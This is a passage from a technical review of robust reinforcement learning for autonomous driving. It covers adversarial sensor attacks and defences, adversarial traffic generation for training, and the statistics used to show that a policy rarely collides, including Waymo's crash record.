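Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked policies that had learned from real traffic. They used recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, to train two policies by behavior cloning, one with a simple network and one with a transformer. A third policy learned by adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's trajectories from human ones. This second network only scores how human the driving looks and doesn't disturb any sensor readings.

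Each policy receives 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicts the car's path over the next 20 steps. Mohan and colleagues ran the policies in an Audi Q8 in real traffic, without letting them control the car. The team then changed each input by up to 0.05 in the direction that increased the prediction error most.

With undisturbed sensor readings, all three policies predicted the end of the path to within 10 cm. A one-step attack on the readings raised the error to between 1.9 and 3.0 m, and a ten-step attack raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 m. No policy was consistently more robust than the others, and adversarial imitation did not protect against these attacks.

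The disturbance is larger than it looks because Mohan and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.05 to every input in its raw units. For a distance in metres, that is 5 cm. For lane curvature, if the unit is 1/m, a change of 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed this bend for 20 m would end up about 9 m to the side. Part of the 8 m error may therefore be a reasonable response to an unrealistic curvature reading. The researchers plan to attack each type of input separately, which would show whether this is the case. They measured displacement, not collisions, and did not test a defence.

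Mohan and colleagues assume that an attacker has bypassed or compromised the perception system, but an attacker who can rewrite the list of nearby cars need not keep the changes within 5 cm. The worst case is more useful as a bound on the effect of ordinary sensor errors, although random errors are usually much less harmful than deliberately chosen ones.

### Smoothing the values around each recorded state

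An offline policy is harder to defend because it can't try out its response to a false reading and learn from the result. A disturbed reading may also look like a state that the data do not cover, where the Q-values are guesses. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) showed that small disturbances made the Q-values of conservative Q-learning jump and its performance fall on a simulated walking robot.

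RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning) adds three terms to the training. The first smooths the Q-values. For each recorded state s and action a, the algorithm searches the neighbourhood of s for the reading ŝ at which the Q-value differs most from the original, and trains the network to reduce

(1 − τ) × (excess of Q(ŝ, a) over Q(s, a))² + τ × (shortfall)²

Overestimated Q-values do more damage in offline RL than underestimated ones, so τ is at most 0.5. If τ is 0.2 and the recorded state has a Q-value of 5, a neighbour with a value of 7 adds 0.8 × 2² = 3.2 to the penalty, while a neighbour with a value of 3 adds 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.

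Smoothing alone can be dangerous, because it may spread the high value of a safe state to an unsafe one next to it. In the earlier slippery-road example, the car could stop in front of an obstacle from 38 m but not from 37 m, so the correct value drops sharply between those distances. RORL therefore trains ten Q-networks and lowers the value of the policy's chosen action in each disturbed state by the standard deviation of the networks' estimates. The remaining term keeps the policy's action probabilities similar across neighbouring readings, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

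Without any attack, RORL averaged 85.7 points on 15 robot datasets, compared with 70.2 for conservative Q-learning and 82.9 for EDAC, the best earlier method. Under attack, it kept more of its performance than EDAC in all three tasks tested. When Yang and colleagues removed one term at a time on one dataset, the penalty for disagreement mattered most and smoothing the Q-values mattered least. So the method's robustness seems to come mainly from extra conservatism around the data.

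RORL assumes that the recordings are correct, so it does not defend against poisoned training data. The intersection study used real driving recordings to show the weakness that RORL addresses, but RORL itself has been tested only on simulated robots that run, hop and walk.

### What a certificate can promise

Testing a policy against an opponent shows only that this opponent found no better attack. Certified robustness means a proof that covers every reading within a stated error limit. Suppose the policy's score for braking exceeds its score for keeping speed by 0.3, and a calculation shows that each metre of error in the measured gap can change this difference by at most 0.2. Then no error below 1.5 m can change the action.

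A common way to calculate how much the network can amplify an error is to bound the amplification in each layer and combine these bounds. The result is usually too pessimistic because the layers' worst cases rarely occur together. If it comes out at 2 per metre instead of 0.2, the certified error shrinks to 15 cm, even though the policy may tolerate 1.5 m.

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the layers. It adds random noise to the reading many times and takes the action that the network chooses most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy readings lead to that action, the action is certain to stay the same for errors up to

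σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 2 m and p at 90%, the limit is 2.6 m. This limit applies to the combined error in all inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares. If all 97 inputs of an intersection policy could be wrong by the same amount, and all had the same scale, the limit would be only 0.26 for each. More noise would raise it, but a policy that has to act on readings with large random errors drives worse.

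Some states can't have a useful certificate. A policy that brakes at short gaps and keeps its speed at long ones must switch between the two at some gap, where even the smallest error can change the action. Successful attacks also limit what a certificate can prove. CARRL collided in 3.7% of drives with disturbances of 0.03, so no correct proof could rule out collisions at that size.

### Getting an unsafe action past the mask

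Training the policy does not make the mask more robust, because the mask is a formula applied to the same kind of readings. In the RSS example, both cars drive at 30 m/s and the required gap is 79 m. If the true gap is 75 m but a 5 m sensor error gives a reading of 80 m, the mask lets the rear car accelerate. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as RSS assumes, the rear car is 4 m short of the gap it needs and hits the stationary car at 5.7 m/s.

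An error in measured speed can do the same even when the measured gap is correct. If the car underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s, the calculated minimum gap falls from 79 to 71 m, so the true gap of 75 m passes the check.

A policy trained behind a mask may be especially vulnerable to such errors. The policies of Krasowski and colleagues became dangerous without the safety layer used in training, and a mask misled by false readings offers no protection while the error lasts. The mask of He and colleagues adds another risk because it forbids braking when the car behind is too close. A false reading of that distance would prevent the car from braking even when it needs to.

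He and colleagues do not specify whether the mask in their tests received the false readings or the correct ones. The zero collisions are evidence that the mask withstands false readings only if it received them. Even then, the evidence is limited, because the opponent had learned to change the policy's decisions, not to cause errors in the mask.

The most direct remedy is to include the sensor error in the check, so that the mask allows an action only if it would be safe in every true state that could have produced the reading. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 5 m and the front car's measured speed by 1 m/s, while the car knows its own speed exactly. In the worst case, the front car drives at 29 m/s, which raises the required gap to 83 m. The distance error adds 5 m, so the mask must require a reading of at least 88 m, and it rejects the reading of 80 m. The RSS proof then holds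 again, as long as the errors stay within these bounds. The car has to keep another 9 m of distance, or 0.3 seconds of headway. A bound wide enough for very rare errors would add much more.

The mask can also compare each reading with the previous one. If the two cars' speeds differ by no more than 5 m/s, the gap can change by at most about half a metre in a 0.1-second step, so a jump from 75 to 80 m must be an error. This check could catch the short, sudden attacks that CARRL trains against, but it would miss an error that grows by 0.4 m per step, which reaches 5 m in 1.3 seconds.

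Giving the mask separate sensors would make a single fault less likely to corrupt the inputs to both the policy and the mask, though fog or glare can affect several sensors at once. None of these measures helps if the sensors miss the car ahead entirely, because the mask then has no gap to check.

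## Turning recorded traffic into hostile traffic

Even with perfect sensors, a policy can crash because another driver cuts in or brakes hard. Recordings contain few such moments, so researchers take ordinary recorded scenes, change another car's path so that it endangers the car the policy controls, and train the policy on the altered scenes in a simulator. The policy learns from the consequences of its own actions, so this is not offline RL, although it starts from the same recordings.

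### How a recorded scene becomes dangerous

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, made such changes fast enough to use throughout training. An earlier method needed minutes per scene, which is too slow when a policy drives through millions of them. CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) loads 500 Waymo scenes into the MetaDrive simulator and turns one car in each into an attacker. A network trained to predict ordinary traffic takes in the first second of the scene and proposes paths for the attacker, with a probability for each. CAT then scores every path:

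score = probability of the path × Σ (probability of a recent drive × αᵏ)

The sum runs over the policy's latest drives through the same scene. Here k is the step at which the attacker's path first overlaps with a given drive, and a drive without an overlap adds nothing. When α is below 1, later collisions count for less because predictions become less certain further ahead.

Suppose the attacker is in the next lane. The network assigns a 60% probability to staying there, 30% to a gentle merge and 10% to a sharp cut-in. The merge would cause a collision at step 30 in one of five equally likely recent drives, and the cut-in would cause a collision at step 15 in four of them. With α at 0.99, the merge scores 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.044 and the cut-in scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.069, so CAT picks the cut-in.

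The simulator then replays the scene with the attacker on that path. The policy drives, the learning algorithm updates it, and the new drive is added to the stored ones. The attacks therefore change with the policy's behavior, but the network that proposes them stays the same.

### An attacker that learns too

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which trains the attacker as well as the driving policy. CAT looks for collisions, whereas ADV-0's attacker tries to lower the policy's total reward, which also covers progress and comfort. Fan and colleagues rejected such a zero-sum game for attacks on sensor readings because their opponent might learn to cause delays rather than crashes. ADV-0 penalizes crashes heavily, so the attacker still benefits from causing them, but it also finds ways to make the car stall at a junction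 or leave its path.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The traffic network proposes several paths for the attacking car.
2. A program estimates the total reward J that the policy would earn against each path. It lays the path over the policy's recent drives and checks for overlaps and lost progress.
3. The program draws one path with a probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), and the policy trains against it.
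4. The program pairs up the proposed paths and trains the traffic network to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours the most harmful path. Suppose the policy would earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 against three paths. With τ at 0.1, the program draws the most harmful path 87% of the time and the least harmful 2% of the time. With τ at 5, it draws all three almost equally often. In the experiments, a τ of 0.1 worked best. At much lower values, the attacker probably overwhelmed the policy early in training, and at 5 it hardly attacked.

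To keep the learning attacker realistic, step 4 penalizes it for departing from a frozen copy of the original traffic network. Making a path 100 times as likely as in the original network adds a penalty of τ × ln 100, or 0.46 when τ is 0.1. On the example's reward scale, the attacker gains from this only if the path lowers the policy's reward by almost half a point. After training, ADV-0's attacks were rarer in ordinary traffic than CAT's but scored about as well on a measure of physical realism.

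The estimate in step 2 ignores how the policy would react to the new attack. When checked against 12,800 full simulations, it ranked pairs of attacks correctly 80% of the time. The policy earned an average reward of 29.9 under the attacks the estimate selected, compared with 27.6 under the worst attacks, so it trains against slightly weaker attacks than intended.

The ADV-0 study also proves that the policy's reward in real traffic is at least its reward under attack minus

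[γ√2 / (1 − γ)] × V_max × √(divergence)

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and the divergence measures how far the attacker has moved from the original traffic network. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of V_max is 140. The bound is then informative only if the divergence is below about 0.0002, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. An attacker that close to ordinary traffic would hardly attack at all, so the case for ADV-0 depends on its experiments.

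### Meeting an unfamiliar attacker

A policy can learn to evade one attacker and still fail against others. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested for this with their generator, SAGE. SAGE trains two copies of a traffic network, one to favour harm and the other realism, and blends their weights, so a single setting adjusts the attacks from ordinary to aggressive. The table shows how four policies fared against two other attackers, CAT and a simple rule-based one.

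| Traffic in training | Collisions, CAT's attacks | Collisions, rule-based attacks | Route completed, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 67.8% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 66.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% | 56.9% |
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% | 66.5% |

Against each attacker, the policy trained against that attacker collided least, and the CAT-trained policy did much worse against the rule-based attacker. Testing a policy with the generator used to train it therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. The SAGE-trained policy came second in both tests, and its gap to the CAT-trained policy on CAT's attacks is well within the variation between runs.

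The ADV-0 study repeated this kind of test with six learning algorithms and five kinds of traffic. The next table gives the average share of runs with a crash.

| Traffic in training | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
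| Recorded only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

Here, driving policies trained with CAT or the rule-based attacker had no advantage when tested against that same attacker, so the effect that Nie and colleagues found is not universal. Policies trained with ADV-0 did best in every test, including in ordinary recorded traffic, but they still crashed in about one in six recorded scenes, which is far too often for any road.

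ADV-0 also reports a more telling test, on real scenes from Waymo's recordings that involved extremely short times to collision, hard braking or rare manoeuvres. With reactive traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained only on recorded traffic. Further training against ADV-0's attacks also lowered the crash rates of two planners that had learned from recordings, PlanTF from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART from 39.6% to 30.5%.

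### Attacks that no driver could avoid

An attacker rewarded for crashes may learn to ram the car from the next lane. Requiring the attacker to behave plausibly doesn't prevent this, because even a normal lane change can leave the car unable to avoid a crash. If every response ends in a crash, the driving policy gets the same penalty for each and can't learn which is better. It may learn only to drive timidly. In SAGE's own traffic, the policy trained against rule-based attacks drove a third more slowly than the one trained with SAGE and completed 50% of its route, compared with 69%.

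*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker using the kind of safe set that FISOR learns, which contains the states from which the tested car can still stay safe. FREA rewards the attacker for being hostile only when the car's current and next states are both in this set. Otherwise, it trains the attacker to let the car get away. At junctions in a CARLA town, a capable driving program collided in 5.0% of runs against FREA and 37.5% against an attacker without this limit. FREA still caused more near misses than normal traffic, so the limit did not make the attacker harmless.

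Chen and colleagues learned the safe set from simulated drives, including unsafe ones that are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic. They found the set unstable, mainly because they had too little data. Their attackers also sometimes broke traffic rules.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) test directly whether a driver could escape. Their method, AlignADV, runs a hand-written expert driver through every altered scene and counts the scene as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision. It then trains the traffic network to prefer solvable attacks. This training cut the number of unsolvable attacks from 606 to 20. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds.

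The 606 were only 4% of all the altered scenes, but an attacker that searches for collisions probably picks them more often than that. The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scene is solvable. It knows the other cars' future movements exactly, so it can escape attacks that would surprise any real driver. It also responds to danger only by braking or accelerating, so scenes that can only be escaped by swerving count as unsolvable, and the policy gets fewer chances to learn to swerve.

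AlignADV also chooses which scenes to practise. It predicts the current policy's chance of success in a scene from the policy's intended actions and Q-values there, together with a record of what the policy does in 149 fixed situations. Its most confident predictions of failure were right 88.5% of the time. A scene with a predicted success rate of 10% gets nine times the weight of one with 90%. This rule would give impossible scenes the most weight, so it depends on the solvability test.

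| Scenes in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, under attack | Steps until crashes fell below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not within 1 million |
| CAT's attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The full method reached the 16% crash-rate threshold in 41% fewer steps than CAT, and its final crash rate in recorded traffic was 26% lower. The saving in steps depends heavily on the threshold, because CAT's final crash rate was 15.95% and it would not have reached a threshold of 15%. The step count also leaves out running the expert and training the predictor. The 26% reduction is about 4 percentage points, or four of the 98 test scenes. Under attack, the reduction was only 12%.

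### Learning in a simulator instead of from a fixed dataset

A simulator built from recordings, with no attacker added, is the main alternative to offline RL. The policy can try actions in the simulator that no recorded driver took.

Waymo researchers tried this on a large scale before most of the offline studies. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy learned by driving in log replay, maximizing its Q-value plus a bonus for matching the recorded human action. TD3-BC combines the same two goals but learns without driving. The simple reward penalized coming within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge, and the policy learned the rest of good driving behaviour from the human data.

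On the most dangerous segments, this policy collided or left the road at least 38% less often than one trained by imitation alone. A policy trained only on the reward also did worse than this one, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. The imitation bonus also kept the car near the recorded path, where replayed traffic is most realistic.

*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi, trains a driving policy called DriveRL from random weights by trial and error, without any imitation. Training uses 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded drives with its own driving test. The recordings supply the starting positions, the maps and the places the car should reach. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow the IDM. Training ran 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors and covered about 330 years of driving in 21 hours.

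nuPlan scores each 15-second drive from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, rule-following and comfort. The table compares DriveRL with the recorded human path and with Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving. In the last column, DriveRL samples up to 63 alternatives to its preferred action, simulates each for one second and switches only if one looks clearly better.

| Test set and traffic | Human path | Diffusion Planner | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
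|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 93.5 | 89.9 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Val14, IDM | 80.3 | 82.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Test14-hard, replayed | 86.0 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Test14-hard, IDM | 68.8 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random, replayed | 94.0 | 89.2 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Test14-random, IDM | 75.9 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

DriveRL averages 93.01, or 93.57 with the search. It beats the recorded human path in all six tests, but the large margins in IDM traffic are misleading because the human was responding to the real cars, and the simulated ones move differently. In replayed traffic, where the comparison is fairer, DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points.

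Recorded traffic may not be essential for such scores. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy by self-play in a simulator that generates its own traffic, with copies of the policy driving all the cars. The policy scored 94.19 on Val14 with IDM traffic, against DriveRL's 94.25. In the same simulator, *TerraTransfer* (2026) used nuPlan's maps but none of its recorded movements. Small differences between such scores mean little, since *DriveZero* lists 93.12 for an earlier method, CaRL, while *TerraZero* lists 90.60 for the same method.

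DriveRL receives exact positions, so Xiaomi trained a second policy to reproduce its driving from camera images. When this policy was trained on DriveRL's paths instead of human ones, its score on a camera-based test fell slightly, from 93.9 to 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 only when the researchers added paths that DriveRL generated to other destinations from the same scene. Recordings cannot supply these paths because they show only where the human went. In a harder test, where the camera policy's actions determined its next camera images, the best version completed only 54.5% of its routes on average.

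### When the simulated drivers are wrong

Simulating people is harder than simulating the car's own motion. Fu and colleagues' policy had apparently learned to rely on IDM cars stopping for it. The attackers in CAT and ADV-0 have the opposite fault. Each follows a path fixed before the drive begins and doesn't brake when a crash is imminent, although most aggressive drivers would.

Smaller choices in the simulator's design matter too. In DriveRL's training, a car that appears late in the recording enters the scene only if the policy's car is within 5 m of where the human was at that moment. A policy that drives 1 m/s faster than the human is more than 5 m ahead after just over five seconds, and from then on it meets no newly arriving traffic.

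A policy trained in a simulator can try actions that nobody took on the road, but it may learn to rely on responses that real people wouldn't give. Offline RL avoids these errors because its transitions come from real traffic. Guillen-Perez's 4.1% collision rate on Waymo data and ADV-0's 15.9% don't show which approach is safer, because the scenes and simulators differ.

A benchmark can hide errors in simulated behaviour if it uses the same traffic model as training. Xiaomi found that self-play hardly improved DriveRL's nuPlan score, and attributes this to the benchmark's rule-based IDM cars, which do not reward natural interaction. The company still used self-play to train DriveRL for real vehicles, because real drivers respond to the car in ways that replayed and rule-based traffic does not. In self-play, however, copies of one policy can settle on habits that people don't share. *DriveZero*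 cites work in which a small amount of human driving corrected this. DriveRL has since driven a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road, but such a demonstration cannot establish a collision rate.

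## What it takes to show that a policy does not collide

A test without collisions is compatible with many true collision rates, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible one. Suppose a policy completes n scenarios without a collision, and its true chance of colliding is p in each. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

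(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 scenarios without a collision, the true rate could still be 0.3% per scenario. A single collision would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

Scenes cut from the same drive are not independent, because they share a road, weather and often vehicles. If the 1,000 scenes came in groups of five that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as 200, and the limit would be 1.5%. The rule also assumes that researchers chose the policy before the test. A policy with a true collision rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a collision, but with 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

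Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that it matters how thoroughly researchers looked for them. In driving tests, the definition of a collision also matters. For example, the 0.0% collision rate that Krasowski and colleagues reported for their verification layer left out crashes that other cars caused.

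A thousand nine-second scenarios amount to 2.5 hours of driving, or 75 miles at 30 mph. According to Waymo, American drivers had 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, counting only crashes reported to the police. At that rate, an average driver would complete 75 ordinary miles without such a crash 99.98% of the time, and a driver who crashed a thousand times as often would still do so 78% of the time. Test scenes are usually harder than ordinary driving, so they are stronger evidence than the same distance of commuting, but nobody knows by how much.

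### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The columns of the table use the 2013 American rates per 100 million miles. All results are at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
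| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The second row is much higher because an estimate that precise requires about 96 events. The figure in the third row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage.

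Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot prove a car's safety before its release. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 11 billion miles would still take over 50 years.

Far fewer miles are needed if the cars are much safer than human drivers. A fleet that reduced deaths by 80% instead of 20% would need about 580 million miles for the same confidence and chance of success. But Kalra and Paddock also point out that the human death rate changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

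The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile. The table's figure of 190 per 100 million miles counts crashes. Measured against that figure, an automated fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost twice as often.

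### Evidence from recordings and simulators

Driving a policy in a simulator is easy, and comparing its actions with recorded ones is easier still, but agreement with the recorded driver does not measure collisions. If each scene has 90 decisions and a policy matches the driver in 99% of them, 1,000 scenes still contain 900 mismatches. These could all be harmless differences in timing, or they could be fatal errors in 900 different scenes.

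In log replay, a policy that drove exactly like the humans would register six or seven collisions in 1,000 scenes because of the recording noise that Fu and colleagues measured. A count of zero would therefore be a reason to check how the researchers counted collisions.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient. The company relies on reactive simulation instead and has simulated tens of billions of miles. By the rule of three, 30 billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper limit on the death rate in simulated traffic at one per 10 billion miles. But if real drivers occasionally do something that no simulated driver does, more simulated miles will not reveal it.

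A formal proof doesn't require counting collisions, but engineers still have to measure how often its assumptions fail, and the rule of three applies to that measurement too. Suppose a proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². To show that this assumption fails less than once per million miles, a fleet would have to drive 3 million miles without observing a failure. Such failures are easier to study than crashes because most hurt nobody and engineers can record them in ordinary traffic.

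### Making danger frequent and correcting for it

Accelerated testing fills the simulated traffic with dangerous manoeuvres, then adjusts the measured crash rate for how often those manoeuvres occur in real traffic. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. A test in ordinary traffic would need 5 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

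The accelerated test makes the other driver cut in during half of the encounters, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality. In 1,000 encounters, the policy meets 500 cut-ins and crashes 50 times. Because cut-ins are 5,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 50/5,000 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or one in 100,000. This is the correct rate, and a test with cut-ins at their real frequency would need about 5,000 times as many encounters to produce 50 crashes.

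In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to choose manoeuvres. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the drivers learned only from critical ones. They then tested a real automated car among simulated vehicles on test tracks, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic.

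The correction is only as accurate as the frequencies it uses. If drivers actually cut in dangerously once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate in the example is five times too low. Recordings provide the least information about these rare manoeuvres. The estimate also leaves out any kind of crash that the test never produces.

CAT and ADV-0 also make dangerous situations frequent, but nobody has weighted the resulting crashes by how often such attacks happen on the road. Collision rates under these attacks can therefore show which of two policies copes better with a given attacker, but not how often either policy would crash per mile.

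### Estimating from the logs alone

Off-policy evaluation uses recordings of other drivers to estimate how well a new policy would perform, without running the policy even in a simulator. The basic method gives each recorded drive a weight. Each step multiplies that weight by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that the driver would choose it. If the policy is twice as likely as the driver to choose the action, the weight doubles. The weighted average of the recorded rewards is the estimate of the policy's reward.

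Over many steps, these weights become very large or very small. In a nine-second drive with 90 decisions, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 5,300, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 1/13,000. A handful of drives can then determine most of the estimate, and adding a few more recordings may change it greatly.

If no recorded drive ends in a crash, the method estimates a collision rate of zero for every policy, even one that accelerates into the car ahead, because every term in the weighted average is zero. Researchers can instead train a Q-network to evaluate the new policy. This avoids the product of weights, but the network must then extrapolate the value of unrecorded actions. Off-policy evaluation is more useful for comparing comfort or progress between policies that drive much like the recorded humans.

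### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the number of crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
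| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The rates in the table correspond to about 180 crashes with an injury for this fleet, three of which involved a serious injury or death. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes in federal records over six months, counting every reportable contact. Many are trivial; in 41% of the reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

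Waymo derives the human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly between areas. For crashes with any injury, it adjusts for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

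The adjustment for under-reporting matters even more for absolute numbers. Waymo (2026) calls it unequivocal that at least 841 people avoided injury. That figure is the difference between the benchmark and the fleet's record. Without the adjustment, it would be about 510. Some adjustment is clearly right, but Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

A record of zero crashes can be weak evidence of safety. By the end of March, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash causing serious injury or death, compared with 1.2 such crashes expected at the human benchmark rate. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. By June, the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles there without such a crash, and Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction, but a fleet as safe as human drivers would still have had about a 15%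 chance of matching that record. Waymo considers even the combined mileage of all five cities too small for a comparison of deaths alone.

### The insurers' comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that automated-vehicle companies filed with the federal government between 2021 and 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report minor contacts that no private driver would report, so the researchers read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

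Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With 64 crashes, chance alone gives this reduction an uncertainty range of roughly 60% to 76%.

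For crashes with injuries, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Results vary more by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that the small reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. If the police there record few minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are.

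The institute's judgement of what is reportable is hard to reproduce exactly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule to the same kind of reports, and 26.8% passed instead of 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

The companies also write the descriptions. Jang found that the language model classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as unreportable because the text never mentioned the airbag. The institute limited this error by counting all these crashes as reportable. Its president, David Harkey, still considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

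### Could something else explain the difference?

Driverless cars often carry no passengers, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Jang looked at crashes that involved a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a minor injury. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. They cannot explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbags deploy even in empty cars, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also lower, by 82%.

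According to Infobae, other critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the figures therefore mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. They still had 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles seem to account for little of the difference, although not every recent car has the best emergency braking.

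Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and hide rare failures and traffic jams. Streetsblog adds that collision counts leave out cars that block ambulances or pass stopped school buses, and argues that human drivers are too low a standard. Quartz (2026) notes that the results apply only to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, because the cars drive nowhere else.

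Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions. This increases statistical power, but a new version could be worse than the average for millions of miles before anyone could detect this from the road record. Waymo says it relies on a separate safety review before each release and uses the road record to check that review afterwards.

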